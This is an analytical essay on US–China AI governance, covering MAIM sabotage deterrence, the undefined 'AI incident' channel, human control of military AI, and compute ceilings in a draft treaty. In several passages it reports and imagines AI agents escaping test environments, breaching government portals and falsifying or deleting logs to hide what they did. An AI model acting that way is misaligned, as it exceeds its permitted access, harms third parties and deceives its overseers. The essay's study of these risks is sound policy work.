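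Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their answer to critics, that MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act first. They liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

MAIM can deter only if the expected loss is large, because its supporters describe the prize as world dominance. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do enough damage. Developers monitor a model's performance during training and can return to the last good copy if somebody spoils it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides sabotaged each other repeatedly, but both continued at a slower pace. He admits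 that this is a small sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI projects are unusually exposed. Leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to put underground, their security is lax, and powerful states could cut off their supply of the best chips for months or years. A serious delay is therefore believable, but it would hurt a rival less than losing the whole project. If the rival expects only to finish a year later, the case resembles *L* at 3, where no wording of the line helps.

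Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or somebody sabotages it, so it might as well try. The reply is that threats should apply only to especially dangerous methods, so that a rival can turn to safer ones and keep most of what it has. This is a good answer, but it depends on a clear line. In the worked example, the rival stops at 6 because it knows it can keep 6. A government that cannot tell which research is safe has less to gain from holding back.

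### The case for an ambiguous trigger

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not define exactly which projects would justify sabotage. Its main example is an intelligence recursion, its term for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which many AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think disruption would clearly be justified in that case. They also deny that deterrence requires precise lines announced in advance, and give three reasons.

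American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

But a state may have many reasons not to black out a nuclear power in peacetime, and the absence of such an attack is weak evidence for any one of them. Deterrence has a poor record against lesser attacks. According to Lonergan, great powers have struggled to deter the development and general use of malicious cyber tools but have done better at deterring specific attacks. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into energy, water and transport networks, apparently to be ready to disrupt them in a crisis. Altman would expect this kind of advance. MAIM is meant to stop a rival from developing something,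 which is closer to the task at which cyber deterrence has done badly.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the example also works against MAIM. The American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government planning to cripple American data centres would have to consider that. If the ambiguous American threat is as effective as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it may deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

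Defenders of an unclear threshold argue that laws often use open words such as "reasonable" and still govern behaviour, and that tax law is almost alone in avoiding such words and is particularly fragile. The claim about tax is wrong. The American tax code lets a business deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, including a "reasonable allowance" for salaries. The broader claim about law is right, but courts with no stake in the case apply those words. Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened would decide whether its rival had gone too far, before the rival could answer.

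The best argument from advocates of ambiguity is that governments can begin with an unclear line and clarify it through continuing talks about particular developments. The Standing Consultative Commission did something like this for testing "in an ABM mode", though little was at stake on that question. Such talks are worth having, but they work by removing ambiguity. The argument therefore supports starting with an unclear line when there is nothing better, but it does not show that the lack of clarity is itself an advantage.

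Hendrycks and Khoja expect that, if talks fail, an early act of sabotage will tell the rival that it has crossed a line. That fits badly with the covert sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends first. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for an attack, so an engineer who sees a run fail for no obvious reason will look for a bug. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that secret sabotage can slow a project without anyone knowing who did it, but it cannot warn a government that believes the failure was an accident.

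They do concede that a line can be too vague. A threat to sabotage any project that reached "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people) would not, they write, shape a rival's expectations. They have to concede this, because a state that drew its line at AGI could not tell whether its rivals had crossed it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a few people think AGI has already arrived, while others expect it within decades.

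Fully autonomous research is a better trigger because some cases would plainly qualify, such as ten thousand AI systems designing new models with nobody in charge. Borderline cases are the problem, and Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all foresee salami slicing in them. AI systems already do much of the programming in AI laboratories, and their share can rise a little with every model without a laboratory ever having to do anything as noticeable as launching a missile.

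The danger may also depend on how far apart the rivals are, which no single laboratory controls. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that superintelligence has no distinct threshold and that this gap is what counts. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would be unlikely to lose its independence. A limit based on this gap would move with either side's progress. A Chinese laboratory could bring the United States back within the limit by catching up, and an American laboratory could exceed it because a Chinese project had failed.

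### Sabotage by mistake

Even a clear line is of limited use if neither side can see whether the other has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing ahead, and sabotage what was actually a national cloud computing service. Or they might fail to notice a new design for AI models and do nothing while China took a decisive lead.

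Arnold doubts that chips, computing power and data centres, which outsiders can observe most easily, are reliable signs of progress. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less money than leading American models cost, partly through better algorithms. Abecassis adds that developers themselves cannot predict exactly how capable a new model will be, and that they can improve it considerably after training. Foreign intelligence services have to judge a model's capabilities with less information than its developers have.

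When an event is rare, false alarms are common even if the intelligence is good. In an invented example, a rival has a 5 percent chance each year of starting an intelligence recursion. Spies notice 90 percent of real cases, and they mistakenly report one in 10 percent of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years they would raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so a state that acted on every alarm would attack harmless work about two times in three. If the false alarm rate fell to 2 percent, there would be 19 false alarms, and about 70 percent of all alarms would be real. An unclear line would raise the false alarm rate, because officials who do not know exactly what counts as a recursion will report borderline projects too.

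A government could attack because it fears a false alarm on the other side. Arnold describes a government that is not close to superintelligence but suspects that its rival thinks it is. It expects sabotage, so it has a reason to strike first, and the rival can work this out too. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of the same danger in a passage that Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

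Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is partly right, because a government that believed its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would consider sabotage even without a doctrine. But a doctrine changes what governments prepare for. If the United States and China expected each other to attack AI projects, each would plan its own attacks and hide its most important work, so each would know less about the other's progress. Agreements not to harden data centres would not prevent a company from keeping its research secret.

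The other reply is that MAIM would lead to inspections, which would reduce mistakes. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must know whether its rival has crossed the line before it can make a believable threat, but the inspections that would tell it are supposed to result from the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with ordinary spying, which would avoid the problem if it were good enough. Arnold suspects that it is not, at least for the United States, since Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than Western ones. The United States would then be more likely than China to act on a mistake.

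They also disagree about how much time a state would have to respond. Abecassis thinks that a recursion could move too fast for outsiders to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. MAIM depends heavily on this estimate. A government with a year to act can protest, demand an inspection and begin with minor sabotage, but one with three weeks would have to choose between doing nothing and going straight to the most severe measures.

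A state cannot respond to a threat it does not know about. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, observes that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always a risk that someone has not heard of it. So far, few governments seem to think in these terms. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese opinion describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of disaster. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think war would become much more likely if an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, were evident. If estimates of a fast explosion are right, it could be too late by then.

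### Earlier lines and resilience

Abecassis would move the line to something outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. A state could define such a line exactly, check it, and have much longer to react. But the line would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Some of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were wary of exact lines for a different reason. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the more it becomes "decoupled" from the danger it is supposed to catch. Chip-making, for example, is far removed from an AI that designs its own successor.

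Others would rather not rely on the threat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks on it. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect its own by dispersing, hiding and hardening them. His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side complete control. He concedes that a single decisive threshold would change the situation, and a promise of restraint would be under great strain if one side believed it was about to lose everything.

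A government that buried a data centre would be following Mazarr's advice, but under MAIM it would also give its rival evidence of hostile intent and a reason to escalate. Unless the two governments had already discussed how to interpret such a building, each could sincerely believe that the other had provoked it.

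## The open terms in US–China understandings on AI, 2024 to 2026

As of the end of November 2026, the United States and China have no treaty on AI. They have a 2024 phrase about nuclear weapons, two parallel statements from September 2026, and an understanding about military operations that an American official described on television.

### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes those talks as the last official AI dialogue before 2026.

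A computer that launched missiles by itself would plainly contradict the phrase, but neither government defined "control" or "decision". Suppose warning software reports 200 incoming missiles and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to accept it. The president still decides, but relies almost entirely on the software's account of events. The American nuclear policy of 2022 was broader, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The joint phrase mentions only the decision, so on a narrow reading AI may do everything that leads up to it.

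Some Chinese experts would not want a much stricter rule. An article from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, mentions possible benefits of using AI there, and urges the two sides to find red lines both can accept.

The United States gained a public commitment that it had been asking China and Russia to make. It had made a similar one with Britain and France in 2022. China gave up little, because its leaders already kept nuclear decisions to themselves and the phrase limited no weapons. China could also appear cooperative without returning to the arms control talks it had suspended in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

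The commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons cannot be verified, because no outsider can check what software runs in another state's nuclear command systems. This matters less than usual, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. The danger is in borderline cases, where a government might think that faster software makes it safer.

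### "Super intelligence" and "AI", September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two countries needed to improve AI governance. The summit also produced the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which Washington used to promote deals and Beijing used to promote a doctrine. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the phrase as "a mutually useful ambiguity".

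The next step came when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
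| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not include this. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. China's foreign ministry replied that China "respects the US side's wording", and that all parties could seek consensus as the technology developed. The Indian newspaper Mint noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version. The ministry's reply stopped short of adopting the term, and China's own text kept "AI".

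On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the new term refers to the same technology. But many researchers, including Hendrycks and colleagues, use "superintelligence" only for systems that far outperform people. A lawyer could read the American text in that narrower sense and argue that the channel covers only systems that nobody has built yet. The order and the Chinese text both count against this argument, and neither government has made it.

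The two sides used different terms at home, so this is not constructive ambiguity in the strict sense, which depends on a shared term. The difference caused no problem in a press statement, but they would have to choose one term, or define two as equivalent, before signing a joint text.

In May, China had spoken of improving governance. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Both governments could still accept a promise "to exchange views", which a state can break only by refusing to talk.

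Before the summit the Americans had kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although reopening them was Beijing's most consistent request. The United States therefore got a dialogue without giving up its main source of pressure, and Trump could say that his new name had caught on. China got a standing dialogue that treats it as the other leading AI power, and it also gave the result a broader meaning. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports foreign minister Wang Yi's statement that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Neither government included that commitment in its sentences about the dialogue.

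### What counts as an incident

Neither text defines an "incident", and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what either side would have to tell the other. At the talks on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a narrower arrangement, in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing did not say whether it accepted this, and neither published text includes the national security condition.

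In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund founder Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would sit at each end of the line.

The American broadcaster VOA collected three proposals for a trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely one is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

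These proposals give different answers in some fairly ordinary cases:

| Event | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a test, reads files on the other country's government portal and breaks nothing | Report | No report | Report |
| An AI-driven attack accidentally shuts a hospital in the other country | Report | Report | Report |
| Thieves copy a leading model | Report only if an agent did it | Report if the economic harm is serious | Report only if they used AI |
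| A model misbehaves in its developer's laboratory, and staff contain it | No report | No report | Report |

The first row matters most at present because it resembles what has already happened. Agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Chan's test would probably exclude the Australian case if it did no lasting damage. Bessent's test could include or exclude it, because a government can choose whether to call almost any intrusion into its systems a national security event.

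A trigger can also be too wide. Sisson offered her first category as a way to sort incidents, and did not propose that governments report all of them. Taken literally as a reporting rule, it would require American laboratories to tell Beijing about every odd result in their research, which no American government would allow. She does want both leaders to be told quickly about incidents involving nuclear command systems and similarly critical infrastructure.

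Even if the two governments agreed on a definition, they would need people to apply it. Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and would then need technical staff to handle them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an arrangement that combines the ability to evaluate models with authority over national security and access to top leaders. Bessent and his Chinese trade counterpart, who negotiated the September understanding, are unlikely to be able to explain a strange entry in a server log.

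Leaving "incident" undefined is easier to defend than leaving "heavy missile" undefined was. The channel bans nothing, so neither government gains a military advantage by interpreting the word in its own favor, and the two sides can broaden or narrow its meaning once they have used the channel a few times. The missing definition can cause a dispute when one side stays silent. If Beijing learned a month late that Washington had known about an intrusion and not called, American officials could say the intrusion was never an incident, and Chinese officials could accuse them of concealing it.

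### "Major" military actions, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions. It attributes the statement on AI only to Xi, but describes a plan for the wider relationship as agreed by both sides.

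Bessent told the television channel CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on something more specific. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
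- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The three versions are different rules. The first forbids a warship's defences from firing automatically at incoming missiles, if the system counts as AI. The other two probably allow it, because shooting down one missile is not a major action. The third version allows a general to order an offensive in which drones choose all their own targets, because a person launched the operation. The first forbids this, and the second could be read either way. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, but there is no other text to check his wording against, since according to VOA no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

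"Major" is vague. An invasion would plainly count, but a blockade or a cyberattack on a port might not, and Bessent gave no numerical threshold like the one the Helsinki negotiators set for "major" manoeuvres. "Involved" is harder to define, because a person can be involved in a decision by approving a list of targets in ten seconds without reading it. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

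Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He said the Chinese military wants AI partly to act faster than its opponents. An army that wants speed and its rival both have a reason to prefer the word "involved" to "control".

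An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to it. But Ihlen had made a note of what he said, and Norway did not deny it. In the US–China case, one side has described an agreement that the other side's published account omits. If an American official later accused China of launching an operation without a human involved, China could reply that it had never promised to involve one.

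So both governments gained something while giving up little. Bessent listed the understanding among the main achievements of the trip and said it would not affect competition over AI. Trump could still reject global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. China appeared responsible without accepting a written limit on its army. It also had a reason not to contradict Bessent in public. New American restrictions on chips had come only days earlier, and Xi was trying to stop the dispute from getting worse, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes.

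The two leaders are next due to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami. That meeting is unlikely to produce a wider definition, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any such definition will probably come from the bilateral dialogue.

### "Human control" in the UN talks

The phrase Xi used in Shenzhen, "meaningful human control", was already used in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed it as the standard in 2013, and many governments took it up. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on inhumane conventional weapons.

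The United States resisted the word "control". A Pentagon directive of 2012 requires that weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American delegates argued that control can be the wrong requirement, because a homing missile that nobody can steer after launch may be more accurate than one that somebody can. The argument is fair for missiles, but the American wording leaves each army to decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

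In 2018 China told the talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described these weapons narrowly. It said their features included having no human control at any point in a task and being impossible to stop once started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that description would hardly restrict anyone.

States adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019, but by the end of 2025 the talks had produced no agreed definition of control. Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the rival terms and makes what is required depend on the context. States had told the negotiators to formulate elements of an instrument in time for a review conference due in November 2026, but had not settled whether it would be binding. The negotiators work by consensus, so any state can block a definition.

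The same difference in vocabulary appears in the bilateral understandings. Xi spoke of human control. Before he left for Shenzhen, Bessent hoped to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and afterwards he spoke of humans being "involved". As Treasury Secretary, he may not have had the Pentagon's directive in mind, but an American lawyer could easily interpret his words to fit it.

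The United States accepted "human control" for nuclear weapons in 2024, although it resists the phrase for other weapons. This is probably because a decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and a president makes it, so it is fairly clear what human control means. It is less clear for an air defence crew, which may face dozens of targets in a minute. The nuclear wording is therefore weak evidence of what the two governments would accept for drone swarms.

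### One intrusion, two classifications

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can hack. The agent escapes its test environment, enters the database of a provincial health department in China, copies some files and deletes part of the log. This is plausible, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

Chinese investigators would see an American source, copied health records and a tampered log, just as they would if an American spy agency had done it. The evidence that nobody ordered it is in the company's own records. A speech published by Tsinghua CISS warns that states could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted by the Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche similarly says it is unclear how either government would assure the other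 that no deliberate attack was under way.

American officials who still thought in terms of Bessent's proposal could decide that some copied health records were not a national security event, treat the matter as a company's mistake, and not call. Chinese officials could classify it as a cyberattack rather than an "AI incident" and respond through their security services. Or they could call it misuse of AI, which Wang Yi said the two leaders had promised to prevent together, and demand an explanation that Washington did not think it owed. The September texts do not rule out any of these readings.

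The countries could also be reversed, with someone using a Chinese model to break into an American government agency. American officials might well call this a Chinese attack, since Bessent has already spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. Beijing could answer that the break-in was an ordinary crime, because the model is free to download and a criminal in a third country was running it.

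A similar disagreement prevented a call between the two countries' defence ministers in February 2023. The United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, while China said the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon requested the call the same day, and China declined. A working line existed, but China considered itself the injured party and did not want to discuss the matter on American terms.

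The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in their 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other at once of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. Because the agreement covered "unexplained" incidents, neither side had to establish the cause before notifying the other. If the AI channel used similar wording, Washington would have to notify China of the escaped agent whatever it thought of the company's conduct, and China could not claim that the notice was a confession.

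The formula would work less well in the reverse case. In 1971, it was clear which country a bomb would belong to. But a Chinese model might run on a rented server in Brazil for a customer in Texas, so the two governments would also have to agree on which of them must call the other.

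## Exact thresholds for AI, and whether early agreements should wait for them

The understandings that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 include no test for whether either country has broken them. Many scientists and former politicians had already asked for one. On 22 September 2025, three non-profit organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its website, *red lines*, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people among the supporters, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

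According to the encyclopedia entry *Global call for AI red lines*, the letter did not ask for any particular red line. That made it easier to sign, since people worried about engineered pandemics and people worried about unemployment could each hope to see their own line on the final list. It also left the hardest part, choosing the lines, to governments. A month before the deadline, the United States and China had got no further toward such an agreement than their summit understandings. Most of the world's leading AI developers are in those two countries, so an agreement without them would restrict little.

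Governments that wanted an exact line could limit the computing used to train a model, ban an intelligence recursion, cap the share of AI research that AI does, or list behaviours that no AI system may show.

### A ceiling on training computation

Developers count the computing behind a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Models that took more computing to train have generally been more capable, so a ceiling on FLOP limits capability indirectly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty from MIRI. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until the world could develop it safely, possibly for decades. It has these limits:

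| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

Sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling. Scher and colleagues' proposal to set a limit below what states already possess has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

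The drafters chose numerical limits because they think caps prevent the disputes that qualitative wording causes. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their definition of superintelligence is also hard to apply, because it covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that. The draft therefore treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to establish how much computing a developer had used.

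The counting rule is careful too. Developers can train with less precise numbers, so that each operation takes less computing power. The draft counts either the total number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a company cannot lower its count this way. But the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company could use an enormous amount of computing to have an existing model write training material for a new one, and argue that this was not training. Its rival would call it part of the run, and they would have the same kind of argument the superpowers had about "place in orbit".

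A ceiling covers the large projects that now lead the field. It misses models that improve through better methods, and existing models that do better with new ways of prompting or more time to work on each answer. It also covers some harmless projects, so the treaty's technical body could grant exemptions in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Computing is easier to inspect than anything else about AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from outside, but the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show that a model will do harm. Large training runs,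 however, need thousands of specialised chips, along with buildings and a great deal of electricity.

The draft would put every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in declared sites that inspectors could visit. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would have to be on site at first, because chips that could securely report their own use are probably two to five years away. A government that agreed to the threshold without these ways to verify it would have to trust its rival to comply.

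### How quickly a ceiling erodes

A ceiling on computation becomes looser over time even if nobody changes it. Suppose a capability takes *C* operations to train today, and efficiency improves threefold a year. The same capability would take *C*/3 operations after one year and *C*/9 after two. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would take *C*/36 after two years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the cost falls a hundredfold |
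|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | *C*/1.8 | *C*/3.2 | *C*/5.8 | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | *C*/3 | *C*/9 | *C*/27 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | *C*/6 | *C*/36 | *C*/216 | 2.6 years |

A hundredfold fall would take a capability from the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²², below which nobody has to report a run.

Scher and colleagues' threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3, so sixfold is a little above the range. But Ho's team measured how well models up to 2023 predicted text, which may be a poor guide to dangerous capabilities now, and AI systems that help with research could speed up the gains.

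Progress can also come in jumps. Ho's team credited the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with a 7.2-fold saving. A similar invention would cut *C* to about *C*/7 at once, and a rival might have little warning.

Erosion also makes inspection harder. The sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, they could produce a model of the same capability in about 81 days, or in about 20 days if the annual gains were sixfold.

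The head of the technical body could therefore change the ceilings immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the change. Amendments to the treaty would also need the council's consensus. A conference would review the treaty every three years.

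The consensus rule stops either country from loosening the ceiling alone, as Scher and colleagues intend. It does much less to stop the ceiling from eroding as algorithms improve. If the two countries disagree about an emergency cut, the old ceiling returns, and it permits more capable models every month. The country with better algorithms would have the most reason to veto a cut. The drafters could reverse the default by making the ceiling fall by two-thirds every year unless both countries agreed to hold it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, such a ceiling would still be four times too high after two years.

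### The research ban and the right to respond

The draft's main answer to erosion is to stop the research that causes it. Article VIII restricts methods that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the computing it needs. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. The article sets no number for either phrase. A 7.2-fold reduction in computing would presumably count as dramatic, but a laboratory could make twenty successive reductions of 10 percent each, which together would cut the computing needed more than eightfold.

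The exact ceiling therefore stays meaningful only as long as a vague rule about research works. A division of the technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which only to monitor, and would answer researchers' questions about the boundary. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines a broad ban, lists and a permanent organisation, but under this arrangement either superpower could veto the technical body's decisions.

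Research is also harder to watch than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They propose interviews, checks on where researchers work, and asylum for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach, and that verifying the ban would take continuing effort.

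The wording of the research ban matters even more because a breach could justify an attack. Under Article XII, a state with "credible evidence" of a breach may take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Outside emergencies, it must try measures such as sanctions first. Scher and colleagues write that similar agreements often leave this possibility implicit, but they state it openly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everybody knows the consequences. An explicit article can also limit abuse. A state that acts must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

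This is better than the secret sabotage that MAIM recommends first, since the target would learn what it had done wrong and how to end the attack. But one of the draft's triggers is less clear than the response. Inspectors could establish that a training run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, but whether a new method had "dramatically" reduced costs is a matter of judgment, and the state that felt threatened could act on its own judgment before anyone else had ruled. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

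A safer draft would permit force only in response to breaches of the exact limits. Disputes about research would go through the draft's ordinary procedure, which gives an accused state five days to explain itself. The drafters would probably object, correctly, that this leaves them without a last resort against a rival that can develop advanced AI with very little computing. The objection is weaker while advanced AI still takes thousands of chips.

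### Thresholds based on AI research

A ban on an intelligence recursion would address the danger more directly than a ceiling on computation, and it would catch a project that needed few chips because it had a better algorithm. But it would miss a dangerous model that people had designed themselves, and a laboratory could get around the ban by keeping one employee to approve whatever the AI systems proposed.

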